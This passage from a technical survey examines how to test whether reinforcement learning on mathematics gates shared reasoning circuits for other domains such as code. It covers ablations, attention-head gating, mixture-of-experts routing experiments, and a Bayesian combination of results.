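To test the last condition, the experimenter changes the signal with the machinery intact and again with it removed. In the toy model, opening the code gate from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the code score from 24 to 40. With the machinery removed, the code score is 20 whether the gate is open or closed.

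The table compares this result with two alternatives that look identical while the circuits are intact. In every row, the experimenter removes the circuit found on mathematics problems and measures the score on code.

| What changing the signal does | Circuit intact: before → after | Circuit removed: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a gate on shared machinery | 24 → 40 | 20 → 20 |
| Adds answers by a route that bypasses the shared machinery | 24 → 40 | 20 → 36 |
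| Opens a gate on a separate code circuit | 24 → 40 | 24 → 40 |

The last row shows why the circuit must come from mathematics. If the experimenter removed code's own circuit instead, a gate on a separate circuit would pass the test, and the result would wrongly favour the domain-gated hypothesis over the parallel-circuits hypothesis.

A bottleneck can produce a false positive, because if removing the parts breaks the model completely, no signal can raise its score, whatever route the signal normally takes. As a control, removing a random set of similar parts should leave the signal's effect largely intact. Partial removal is even more informative, since halving the parts' strength should halve the effect of a real gate from 16 points to 8 (raising the score from 22 to 30), while a signal that bypasses them should still add 16.

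### Domain labels and domain gates

Programs and proofs use different words and symbols, so almost every layer of a model probably contains information about the domain. A simple classifier could extract that information from the model's activations even if no reasoning circuit used it. The classifier can therefore find a domain label, but only an intervention can show whether that label also acts as a gate.

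The head that Guo and colleagues examined most closely, in Llama 2 7B, attended mainly to the sink on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Zeroing its output made the model clearly worse at predicting code and hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia. The head's contribution therefore depends on the type of text, but the researchers only removed the head and did not change whatever switches it on. A head that does almost nothing on prose could also belong to a separate code circuit.

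Attention to the sink is a rough guide to which heads are inactive. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also considers the values a head copies and the output it produces. A search for gates has to examine heads individually, because averages over a whole model can hide switching. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found almost no difference across 17 types of text in its overall measure of attention to the sink, but some heads could still have switched on while others switched off.

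Evidence that domains use shared parts to different degrees does not establish a gate either. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* looked for heads that make Llama 3.1 8B repeat irrelevant words from the prompt, such as "Tokyo" when the question is about China's capital. Removing 80 heads chosen using a mixture of 19 relation types reduced the problem about as much as removing heads chosen for the exact type. Yet removing heads chosen for one type helped more on related types than on unrelated ones. A gate could explain this pattern, but so could a common set of heads and a few specialised ones, and the researchers did not look for a signal that controls the common heads.

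Even a signal that changes the output may not be a gate on shared reasoning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from several sources, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. The model summarised the source in a vector. When the researchers replaced one source's vector with another's, the model made predictions for the other source. The vector clearly affects the predictions, but it might do so by selecting one of several memorised solutions instead of adjusting a common procedure. The removal test would help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

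### The same facts under different instructions

The small-graph experiments by Mohapatra and Bassett come closer to a full test because they keep the facts constant and change only the question. Each prompt specified whether the arrows A→B, B→C and A→C were present. One question was whether the first two arrows were both present, making a path from A to C. The other was whether the direct arrow from A to C was present.

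In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they selected three attention heads at increasing depth and one later point in the residual stream. For each instruction, they measured each site's influence on every later site, which is how far the later site's activity moves when they push the earlier one by a fixed amount. They also measured each site's importance, which is how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls when they replace the site's activity with its average. The four sites give a profile of six influence values and a profile of four importance values. The angle between a model's profiles of the same kind for the two instructions shows how much the pattern changed, regardless of its overall size.

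Influence often changed with the instruction. In the smallest model, a Falcon, the new instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on the third head but cut the first head's influence on the later point in the stream by 22%. The influence profile rotated more than the importance profile in all four models where the researchers compared them. The difference was 30.2 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, 14.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12.0 in Qwen3-14B and 0.8 in a larger Falcon model. An ablation study could miss such changes because it measures only importance.

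This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the later point in the stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance profile's squared length, so the profile can hardly rotate. With only the three heads included, influence rotated more than importance in Qwen and Llama but less in Gemma and Falcon, and none of the differences was statistically clear. Changing the signal itself gives better evidence for gating.

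For that experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett used Gemma and Qwen with simpler instructions to read either Fact 1 or Fact 2. They calculated the average difference in activity between the two instructions and added it before layer 12, leaving the written instruction at "Fact 1". They also ran the reverse edit. Each model switched to the other fact's answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts required different answers, and kept the correct answer on all 512 where they required the same one. Two random edits of matching size changed none of the 1,024 answers.

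The edit also changed what fixed heads responded to. The researchers measured how much each head's output changed when they altered one fact, as a share of its response to all three facts. In Gemma, Fact 2's share rose by 78.9 percentage points in the second head and 97.1 in the third. In Qwen, it rose by 68.7 and 91.8 points. The squared distance between the influence profile and the one normally seen under the other instruction fell by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

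They then tested whether the connection between the second and third heads had changed. Before and after the edit, they pushed the second head in two directions, recorded the third head's response, and built a map that predicts the response from the push. Next, they gave the second head the output it would have had if a fact in the prompt were different, and used the maps to predict the third head's response. Using the map for the model's current state instead of the average of both maps reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

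The Gemma result is convincing because its state-specific map accounts for about 82% of the third head's squared response. In Qwen the equivalent figure is 19%, so even the right map leaves most of the interaction between these two heads unexplained.

The edit clearly alters shared parts while the problem stays fixed. It also cannot carry the answer, because the researchers calculated the vector from graphs on which both instructions had the same answer, and they used that same vector whatever the facts were. But the edit distinguishes two instructions rather than two domains, and it redirects the heads to another fact without necessarily strengthening their effect.

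Mohapatra and Bassett did not test whether the effect vanishes without the shared heads. In their closest experiment, they kept the edit in place and restored the unedited output of either the second or the third head. This reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer. Most other heads in the later layers had also switched to the other fact, so a removal test would need to remove a large group of heads and, as a control, random groups of the same size.

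### Heads that misfire in another task

An earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, shows that shared components can work in one task and fail in another because they receive the wrong input. It compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the prompt says that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the correct answer is the recipient, Matthew. In the second, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the correct answer is the pencil's colour.

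The model always ranked the right name above the wrong one but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although its answer was always one of the three colours on offer. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 appeared in both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, and late "mover" heads copy the answer.

The two circuits differ mainly in the middle. In the name task, three inhibition heads stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name. In the colour task, these inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours, right and wrong, so their signal doesn't help. A fourth head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, mostly attends to the first token in the colour task.

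When the researchers forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and forcing only the fourth head gave 78.1%. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as their role in the name task predicted, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

This is good evidence that the inhibition and mover heads can do the same job in both tasks, but not that a gate controls them. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the wrong colours, so the intervention gave the heads missing information as well as switching them on. The researchers suspect that information about which object the question concerns reaches the end of the prompt too late for the inhibition heads to use. A deeper model might solve that problem without a gate.

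A mathematics circuit may fail on code because earlier layers haven't put the program into a form it can use. An experimenter looking for a domain gate should rule this out too. If a closed gate is the cause, opening it should help without the experimenter supplying any information specific to the problem being solved.

### Gates in small trained transformers

Small transformers sometimes learn gates that nobody built in. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained models with two layers, two attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Each item in a sequence contained a symbol, the name of one of two memory registers, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. The model had to report whether each new symbol matched the one already stored in the named register.

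In the model the researchers examined, the same heads served both registers. Attention from one token to another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second's key. The keys controlled which items were available for later use. Stored items received 86.8% of the second layer's attention and ignored ones 0.4%. When the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in one item's keys alone, attention moved away from that item every time. The queries selected the register, and changing the register in the query alone made the model read the other one.

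They then trained 20 more models from different random starting weights. Five reached 100% accuracy, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models quickly learned to pass both tests for gating, while many of the others failed them. A model can therefore reach high accuracy without this gating mechanism, and an experimenter who examines only one training run could draw the wrong conclusion about what the task requires.

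Other experiments suggest what causes a gate to form during training. Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to predict the next letter from the current one, except after three trigger letters, when it had to copy the preceding letter. The attention head became active after the triggers and otherwise attended to the sink. Removing it ruined copying but left the other predictions unchanged. They explain that a head shifts its attention to the sink when its usual output would make predictions worse. Similarly, when Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, it developed the gate on label lookup only when training penalised retrieval.

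A single-domain RLVR run on mathematics contains no programs, so it can't penalise the model for using its mathematics circuits on code. If large models learn in the same way, such a run would put little pressure on the model to build a new domain gate, though it could open one that already exists. A mixed run is more likely to create a new gate, because a habit that is useful in mathematics can lower the reward in code.

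### Comparing gates before and after RLVR

The most important missing test of the domain-gated hypothesis is a comparison of gates before and after RLVR in several domains. *Backtracking is Decorative* did part of this, but only for backtracking. Nobody has done it for a reasoning skill that determines whether answers are right.

The experimenter would start with a signal that meets the four conditions in the base model or in a specialist. They would then run both models on the same mathematics problems and swap only the gate's value between them. The table shows the toy model's mathematics scores, with a base score of 40.

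| What mathematics training changed | Specialist | Specialist with the base model's gate | Base model with the specialist's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opens from 0.5 to 0.75 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Strength rises from 1 to 1.5 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Both | 65 | 50 | 50 |

An ungated shared circuit would give the same scores as the second row, so the experimenter also has to compare domains. They would measure every gate in each of the mathematics, code and logic specialists, and repeat each training run with another seed. If gate training is domain-specific, the mathematics run should open the mathematics gate much more than the code gate, and the code run should do the reverse. If every run opens all the gates equally, the signal is more like the learned timing of reasoning steps, which may not depend on the domain.

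*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines when a circuit for detecting added concepts emerges in training. The circuit was absent from base models. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the ability to distinguish real disturbances from false alarms first appeared after preference training with DPO, before the final reinforcement-learning stage. The same approach could show whether a reasoning gate appears before or during RLVR.

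To follow a candidate gate through a training run, the experimenter could use Fixed-SAE Track, the frozen-dictionary method from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. The dictionary would show when the gate's feature became more active, but not whether that activity had a larger effect on the shared machinery, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test with and without the machinery at several checkpoints. Because the gate may be widely distributed, they should also exchange the activity of a whole layer, averaged over many problems, before narrowing the exchange to a few directions.

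## Mixture-of-experts models as a test of domain gating

Every expert layer in a mixture-of-experts model has a router, so experimenters do not have to search for a gate. They can record the router's choices and override them.

### How top-k routing works

A typical router is a single matrix P with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's current activity **h** by P to get a score for each expert, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

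**g** = P**h**

output = sum over the top k experts of (weight of expert e) × (output of expert e)

A softmax usually turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose k is 2, the softmax covers only the chosen experts, and four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a domain signal adds 1.5 to the third expert's score, it switches the second expert off, switches the third on with a weight of 0.38, and lowers the first expert's weight to 0.62. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 such layers, each of which runs 8 of its 128 experts, so it selects 384 experts for every token.

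Developers usually add a load-balancing penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally, because otherwise it tends to learn to send most tokens to a few of them.

A router is a gate by construction, but it does not necessarily gate by domain. A router that did separate the domains could even be evidence against the domain-gated hypothesis. Suppose mathematics tokens always went to experts 1 to 8 and code tokens to experts 9 to 16. The two domains would then use different machinery in that layer, as the parallel-circuits hypothesis predicts. Domain gating requires shared experts controlled by a domain signal. A circuit can also combine the two arrangements, because attention heads process every token regardless of routing.

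### Do domains use the same experts?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (*The Illusion of Specialization*, 2026) found a "standing committee", a small group of experts that dominates in every domain. They ran three models on MMLU, sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains, and averaged the routing weight each expert received. The most heavily weighted experts for pairs of domains had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.87, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 by chance. Committees of one to five experts received up to 70% of a layer's routing weight.

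By default, however, they recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. At that point on a multiple-choice exam, the model is about to name an option, whatever the subject. They also tested one of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on web text in ten languages and again found small committees. Across the 14 layers they report, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, only 8 of which also belong to the exam committee for the same layer. Random committees of these sizes would share about one member in total. Some experts do seem to form a common core, but most of the committee depends on the kind of text.

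Suppressing a committee of experts in any one of the three layers that the main results highlight cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's MMLU score from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. Of the questions it still answered, it got only 5% to 19% right, which is worse than guessing among four options. This looks more like a bottleneck than a loss of reasoning. The researchers did not suppress random experts for comparison.

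Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing by the similarity of hidden states, meaning the activity **h** that reaches the router. Since the router only multiplies **h** by a matrix, two tokens i and j satisfy

‖P**h**ᵢ − P**h**ⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖

Nearly identical states therefore get nearly identical scores. The researchers proved a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which real activity varies most, and confirmed the pattern in five models. But very different states can also go to the same experts, because P discards some directions.

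This explanation is compatible with domain routing. Two passages from the same collection had more similar hidden states than a mathematics passage and a general web passage did, and the router sent similar passages to similar experts. But the explanation shifts the question to the computation before the router, because any domain signal would already be in the residual stream and the router would only read it.

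Load balancing can hide a domain signal. Suppose every token in a training batch has the state **μ** + **ξ**, where **μ** is common to the batch and **ξ** varies. To spread the tokens evenly, the router has to make P**μ**, the contribution of **μ** to the experts' scores, the same for every expert, so **μ** no longer affects routing. In a small batch drawn mostly from one domain, **μ** could include the domain signal, and balancing would then train the router to ignore it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest a related explanation for an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches lose their specialisation. If a router treats mathematics and code alike, the reason may therefore be the balancing penalty rather than a shared reasoning circuit.

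Their results also show that the experimenter has to record routing while the model writes its solution. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model used nearly the same experts to read a hard exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction loss by less than 10% on prompts, but by much more on written solutions. RLVR rewards the solutions, so the last token of a question is a poor place to look for its effects.

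The choice of solutions also affects which experts are used. The researchers ran many models' answers to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models. When two models' solutions to the same problem were compared, about 60% of the most-used experts were the same. The overlap was no greater than between one model's solutions to two different problems. The mathematics and code specialists should therefore process the same text, as in a crosscoder comparison.

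### Many small specialities in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, asked what a single expert is for. They used a sparse dictionary to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert. They then wrote a short description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one narrow speciality would have all 20 features in one cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Picking 20 features at random would give

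50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but each handles many small, apparently unrelated "micro-domains". Lasy and colleagues compare this to superposition, because subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing over small batches would have the same effect, because it forces the router to spread one subject's tokens over many experts.

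Eleven clusters could still reflect a preference for a broad domain, because mathematics alone could fill several of the 50 clusters, such as fractions, geometry and the layout of equations. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so it can't show how many experts respond to the same feature.

### Different neurons inside the same experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts. For each neuron they calculated

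importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activity)²) × (length of the neuron's output vector)

and listed the top 6.25% in every layer. They used nine groups of text, covering code, mathematics, medicine, general chat and Chinese, most of them both as free text and as multiple-choice questions. In six models, two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their listed neurons. Samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, and random lists would share about 6%.

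Routing alone could produce some of this difference, because a neuron does nothing when the router skips its expert. To test this, the researchers asked how much two domains would overlap if they used each expert to different degrees but ranked the neurons within it in the same order. Suppose expert A supplies six neurons to the mathematics list and two to the code list, while expert B supplies two to mathematics and six to code. With the same order in both domains, the lists would share two neurons from each expert, or four out of eight. A lower overlap means the domains also rank the neurons within the experts differently.

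Across the six models, this calculation limits overlap to between 29% and 49%, well above the measured 15% to 24%. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because even two samples from one domain don't match perfectly. Multiplying each model's limit by its same-domain overlap roughly corrects for this and lowers the limits to between 19% and 30%. All six measured overlaps are still below their limits, but only by about one percentage point in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The calculation also errs in the other direction by overstating the effect of routing, since the number of neurons an expert supplies depends partly on what those neurons do.

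A second test supports the researchers' conclusion. They divided each neuron's score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert had received, which removes the effect of how often the router used the expert. Overlap within domains still exceeded overlap across domains by 27 to 40 points.

Vocabulary does not explain most of the difference either. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every sample, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was still 74% to 91% as large. The same token activates different neurons depending on its context, and that context includes the format of the task. Free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons, averaged over several list sizes. A comparison of mathematics with code should therefore use the same format for both.

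The researchers also removed neurons by zeroing them. Removing the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4%, and removing the top 10% for mathematics reduced the GSM8K score to at most 1.1%. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points. The top neurons are clearly necessary, but Zhou and colleagues tested each set only on its own domain. Zeroing the code neurons might also have destroyed performance in mathematics, since each set includes neurons that other domains use. Without tests of each set on other domains, the experiment can't establish even a single dissociation.

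### How all four findings can be true

Suppose every token in both domains is routed to expert 5, where one group of neurons responds to mathematics and another to code. The router log would show complete sharing, even though the two domains would have no important neurons in common. A dictionary would connect expert 5 with unrelated subjects, and tokens with similar hidden states would be routed there together. The results of all four studies would therefore appear in this one expert.

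Many experts in real models do prefer some domains. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that were on the list for only one group of text. Between 66% and 83% of these neurons were in experts where that group was overrepresented, and those experts made up 13% to 23% of the total. On new text, they received a larger share of the routing from their own domain than from the others. The difference ranged from under 4 percentage points in the older Qwen1.5 to 26 in Qwen3, so a conclusion about one model's router may not hold for another's.

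If two domains use the same expert, that is therefore only weak evidence that they share a circuit, just as it would be if they used the same MLP block. Finding that different neurons matter in each domain is also weak evidence for parallel circuits, because a domain signal could change which neurons respond within the same components. The studies describe fully trained models, and none compares RLVR specialists.

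### What training changes

Zhou and colleagues also tracked neuron importance through training in three families of models. In pretraining, the median rank correlation of neuron importance between consecutive checkpoints was 0.94 for OLMoE and 0.84 for OpenMoE. In post-training it was above 0.99, and most of the remaining change came from supervised fine-tuning. Later stages, including preference training, barely changed the ranking.

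This favours the view that later training works with existing parts, but a rank correlation over a whole layer can miss a small circuit. If 0.2% of the neurons (about 130 per layer in OLMoE) took new ranks at random, the correlation would still be about 0.998. The researchers also measured importance on fixed texts, not on the models' own solutions, and none of their comparisons isolates RLVR in a single domain.

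Router logs alone can miss changes inside the experts, because a router can keep making the same choices while the experts change. In 209 of 240 selected transitions during OLMoE's pretraining, the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90 even though at most 5% of the routing load had moved between experts.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, report the opposite pattern in a model that answers questions about sound. They trained Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using rewards for correct answers and for reasoning that a language model judged to be good. They then measured

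drift = ‖weights after − weights before‖ / ‖weights before‖

In layer 45 of 48, the router's drift was about 0.0018 and the experts' about 0.0006. He et al. conclude that training mainly changed the routing and left the experts' knowledge in place.

The threefold difference holds only near the top of the model. In the first layer, the experts drifted nearly four times as much as the router. The two could also drift by different amounts even if both mattered equally, because a router receives a training signal from every token, while each expert receives one only from the tokens sent to it. If the researchers compared weights in 16-bit form, rounding could also distort the ratio. Because training used only audio questions, the experiment can't show whether another domain would have moved the router differently.

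*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a more informative intervention. When the developers let the router train, the load across experts became badly uneven within 20 steps. In one layer, the busiest expert went from 6 to 16 times the average load, and the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. The developers then restored the router's original weights and left everything else as trained. The load returned almost to its original balance and benchmark scores did not change, so whatever the model had gained by then did not depend on the changes to the router.

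The developers went on to freeze the router, and the model continued to improve normally. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without large router drift, at least in this model. The twenty-step result alone could not show this, because twenty steps is early in a run and the scores might have depended on the router later.

### Why shifting routes destabilise reinforcement learning

To save computing time, trainers often generate a batch of answers with one version of the model and then update the weights several times. Each update compares the new and old probabilities of the tokens in those answers:

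ratio = (probability under the new weights) / (probability under the old weights)

GRPO limits the useful range of this ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. In a dense model, a small update normally changes the ratio smoothly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small update can push one expert's score just below another's, so that a different expert processes the token. If that change raises the probability of a token in a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, which is over the limit, and the token contributes nothing more to the update.

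Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, cite an estimate that about 10% of the chosen experts change after an update. When they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with ordinary GRPO, its average on five mathematics tests fell from 74.2% to 71.5%. Their own method, which gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted, reached 77.1%. Two existing methods that average the importance ratio over a whole answer reached 76.4% without correcting for routing, so most of the recovery came from the averaging.

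Even with identical weights, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly differently and choose different experts. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes how this mismatch adds to the effect of outdated weights. One remedy is routing replay, which records the experts chosen earlier and makes the trainer reuse them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) also addresses this mismatch.

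Studies disagree about whether freezing the router, the simplest remedy, works. It worked in *MiMo-V2.6*, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that neither freezing nor replay made training stable enough. They tested a small model that uses one expert per token, so any change of expert replaces the layer's whole expert output. In a model that uses eight experts per token, replacing one usually matters less.

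Before interpreting the router in a released specialist model, an experimenter has to find out which of these choices its developers made. If they froze the router, the model can't have learned a new gate in the router's weights. If they trained it without safeguards, some of the router's drift may be a side effect of instability.

### Freezing, swapping and forcing routes

Three interventions would test how routing relates to the hypotheses. The table applies the toy model to a pure version of each hypothesis. The base model scores 40 in mathematics and the mathematics specialist scores 50. In the gated case, the router acts as the gate and training opens it. In the parallel case, each domain has its own experts and training strengthens the mathematics experts.

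| Hypothesis | Mathematics score after training with a frozen router | Mathematics score of the specialist with the base model's router | Code score of the base model, before → after forcing mathematics routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuit | 50 | 50 | 40 → 40 |
| Domain-gated, gate in the router | 40 | 40 | 24 → 40 |
| Parallel circuits | 50 | 50 | 40 → 20 |

Freezing and swapping show whether the gain depends on changes to the router. Neither test can distinguish a shared circuit from parallel ones. A gated model whose common experts became stronger would also give the same scores of 50. In the toy model, forcing one domain's routing on another distinguishes all three hypotheses, because it sends code through the experts that mathematics uses.

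A router with frozen weights can still select different experts for a token, because its input is the residual stream, which training can alter by changing an attention head in an earlier layer. To hold the selections fixed, the experimenter has to run the base model on the same text and impose its expert selections on the model being trained. If the mathematics gain remains when the router is frozen but disappears when the selections are fixed, training probably changed a gate upstream of the router.

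Instead of freezing the router, an experimenter can train it alone and keep the experts fixed. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) does this for the last layer, raising the probability of experts on routes that predict the text better. An experimenter could use RLVR to train only the routers, in every layer, on mathematics alone. Any gain would have to come from better use of the existing experts. If performance on code also improved, the change would not be specific to mathematics.

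Router swaps are hard to interpret because routers and experts adapt to each other during training. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) exchanged routers between two models, one trained with eight experts per token and the other with between six and ten. The routers' choices differed by only about 0.6 of the eight experts per token. The second model's router improved the first model, and the first model's router made the second worse, but neither combination performed as well as the original second model. A drop after a swap could therefore mean that the router was responsible for the gain, or only that the new router doesn't fit the experts. The experimenter should also put the specialist's router into the base model. If mathematics performance improves, a poor fit can't explain the improvement.

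Forcing routes is harder, because the tokens of a proof and a program don't line up. One solution is to shift the router's scores by the average difference between the domains:

new scores on code = old scores + (average scores on mathematics − average scores on code)

The router is then more likely to choose the experts it uses most for mathematics, but its choices still vary between code tokens. For closely matched problems, the experimenter could instead copy the expert choices token by token.

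Almost any rerouting will do some damage, so a fall in the code score is weak evidence for parallel circuits. As a control, the experimenter could take a shift from ordinary prose and scale it until it changes as many expert choices as the shift being tested. A rise in the code score would be much more informative, since damage rarely improves a program. If removing the experts that mathematics depends on also eliminated the rise, the router would have passed the main test for a gate on shared circuits.

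If forced routing changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret. Forced routing moves tokens between experts but doesn't control which neurons respond inside each expert. If the domains differ mostly in which of those neurons respond, as the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest, the gate could lie inside the experts, and the intervention would miss it.

### What carries over to dense models

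A domain signal found through a router in a mixture-of-experts model should also be relevant to dense models, because the signal would be in the residual stream, which both kinds of model have. The gate of a SwiGLU neuron reads the stream much as a router does, so an experimenter could look for a similar direction in a dense model and test it by steering. Attention-based gates also work the same way in both kinds of model.

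The amount of separation may not carry over to dense models. A dense model has no load-balancing penalty, so nothing forces it to divide the work. Zhou and colleagues' cross-domain overlaps for the top 12.5% of neurons are between 0.13 and 0.18 when converted to the Jaccard scale. In the dense 4-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues studied, the overlaps for the top 10% ranged from 0.26 to 0.52. The two studies used different texts and different measures of activity, so the architecture may explain only part of the gap. Measuring a dense and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family on the same solutions would give a fairer comparison.

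Router instability has no direct equivalent in a dense model, where a small update cannot suddenly send a token to different weights. Finding no domain gate in a router is also weak evidence that dense models have none, because load balancing may have suppressed the gate in the router, or the mixture-of-experts model may gate its circuits through attention or individual neurons instead.

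## Reading the results together

Most of the tests leave at least two hypotheses possible, so an experimenter has to combine several. The table covers reinforcement learning on mathematics, with code as the other domain. The last column is for the rival account that training only brings out existing skill or teaches a format.

| Test | Shared circuit | Domain-gated | Parallel circuits | Elicitation or format |
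|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code score after mathematics training | Rises | Rises only if the code gate is open | Stays the same | Rises, but not after format controls or at many attempts |
| Overlap of neurons changed by mathematics and code training | High or low | Often low | Usually low | Similar after format-only training |
| Overlap of active neurons | High | High | Low, apart from general text processing | Much the same in the base model |
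| Features that mathematics training strengthens | Also stronger on code | Stronger on code only if the common machinery changed | Barely active on code | Also stronger after format-only training |
| Removing the mathematics circuit | Harms both domains | Harms both domains | Harms mathematics only | Harms the base model about as much |
| Merging interaction on code | About zero | Positive if one update opens the gate and the other strengthens the machinery | About zero | Zero or negative, and a format-only update does as well |
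| Mathematics checking direction added on code | Helps | Helps only with the code gate open | No effect | Helps the base model as much |
| Opening the code gate | No such gate | Helps code | Helps code only by a route outside the mathematics circuit | Helps the base model as much |
| Forcing mathematics routing on code | No change | Helps, if the router is the gate | Harms code | No separate prediction |

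Ablation most clearly distinguishes parallel circuits from common machinery. Active overlap also distinguishes them, but less reliably, because superposition can put unrelated features in the same neurons. Score transfer can distinguish a shared circuit from parallel ones, but not a closed gate from a separate circuit.

Shared and gated circuits should give the same results in tests of ablation and active overlap, so more tests of those kinds cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes a gate, forces a route or combines two updates. The overlap of changed neurons does not reliably distinguish any two of the three hypotheses.

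Comparing features can introduce its own bias, in favour of parallel circuits. Training can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. If mathematics and code training rotated the same feature in different ways, it could look like two separate features.

Elicitation is compatible with all three layouts, so its column mostly compares the specialist with the base model or a format-only run. Without those comparisons, even a large gain is weak evidence of new reasoning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained small models to play tic-tac-toe with GRPO and tracked their internal features across checkpoints. Their play improved dramatically, but the paper attributes this to better use of prompt features and reports no higher-level strategic reasoning.

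### The smallest decisive set

Two interventions can distinguish between the three hypotheses. The experimenter first removes the circuit found on mathematics problems and measures the excess damage to code performance. They then open the suspected code gate, once with the mathematics circuit intact and once with it removed.

| Removing the mathematics circuit | Opening the code gate | Best explanation |
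|---|---|---|
| Harms code | Helps code, but only while the circuit is intact | Domain-gated |
| Harms code | Has no effect | Shared circuit, or a gate that the search missed |
| Spares code | Helps code with or without the circuit | Parallel circuits, with a gate on the code circuit |
| Spares code | Has no effect | Parallel circuits, or backups that hide the damage |

The second row is the least conclusive, because failing to find a gate doesn't prove that none exists. The gate may already be fully open on code, in which case trying to close it is a more sensitive test than trying to open it. A gate in a given layer is unlikely if replacing the whole layer's average activity on code with its average on matched mathematics problems doesn't change how strongly the circuit acts.

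Both interventions show which parts the domains use. To learn what reinforcement learning changed, the experimenter has to repeat them on the base model.

The four-model merging experiment is a useful check because a mistake in the circuit search can't affect it. A positive interaction on code problems that need no mathematics supports gating, but an interaction of zero doesn't rule out any of the three hypotheses. If the two interventions suggest that the circuit is ungated but the interaction is clearly positive, the search probably missed a gate.

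### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule turns several results into one set of probabilities. For each hypothesis, the experimenter multiplies its starting probability by the likelihood of each result, meaning how probable that result would be if the hypothesis were true:

P(hypothesis | results) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(result 1 | hypothesis) × P(result 2 | hypothesis) × …

They then rescale the products to sum to 1. Suppose the experimenter obtains the four results below, and gets the last one by opening the code gate in the mathematics specialist. The likelihoods in this example are invented.

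| Result | Shared | Gated | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed neurons overlap weakly | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Active neurons overlap strongly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ablation harms both domains | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Opening the gate helps the untrained domain | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.0810 | 0.3584 | 0.0027 |
| Probability, from equal starting chances | 18% | 81% | 1% |

After the first three results, the probabilities are 46% for shared, 51% for gated and 3% for parallel. Opening the gate helped, which multiplies the odds of gated against shared by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it had not helped, the final probabilities would have been 74% for shared, 20% for gated and 6% for parallel.

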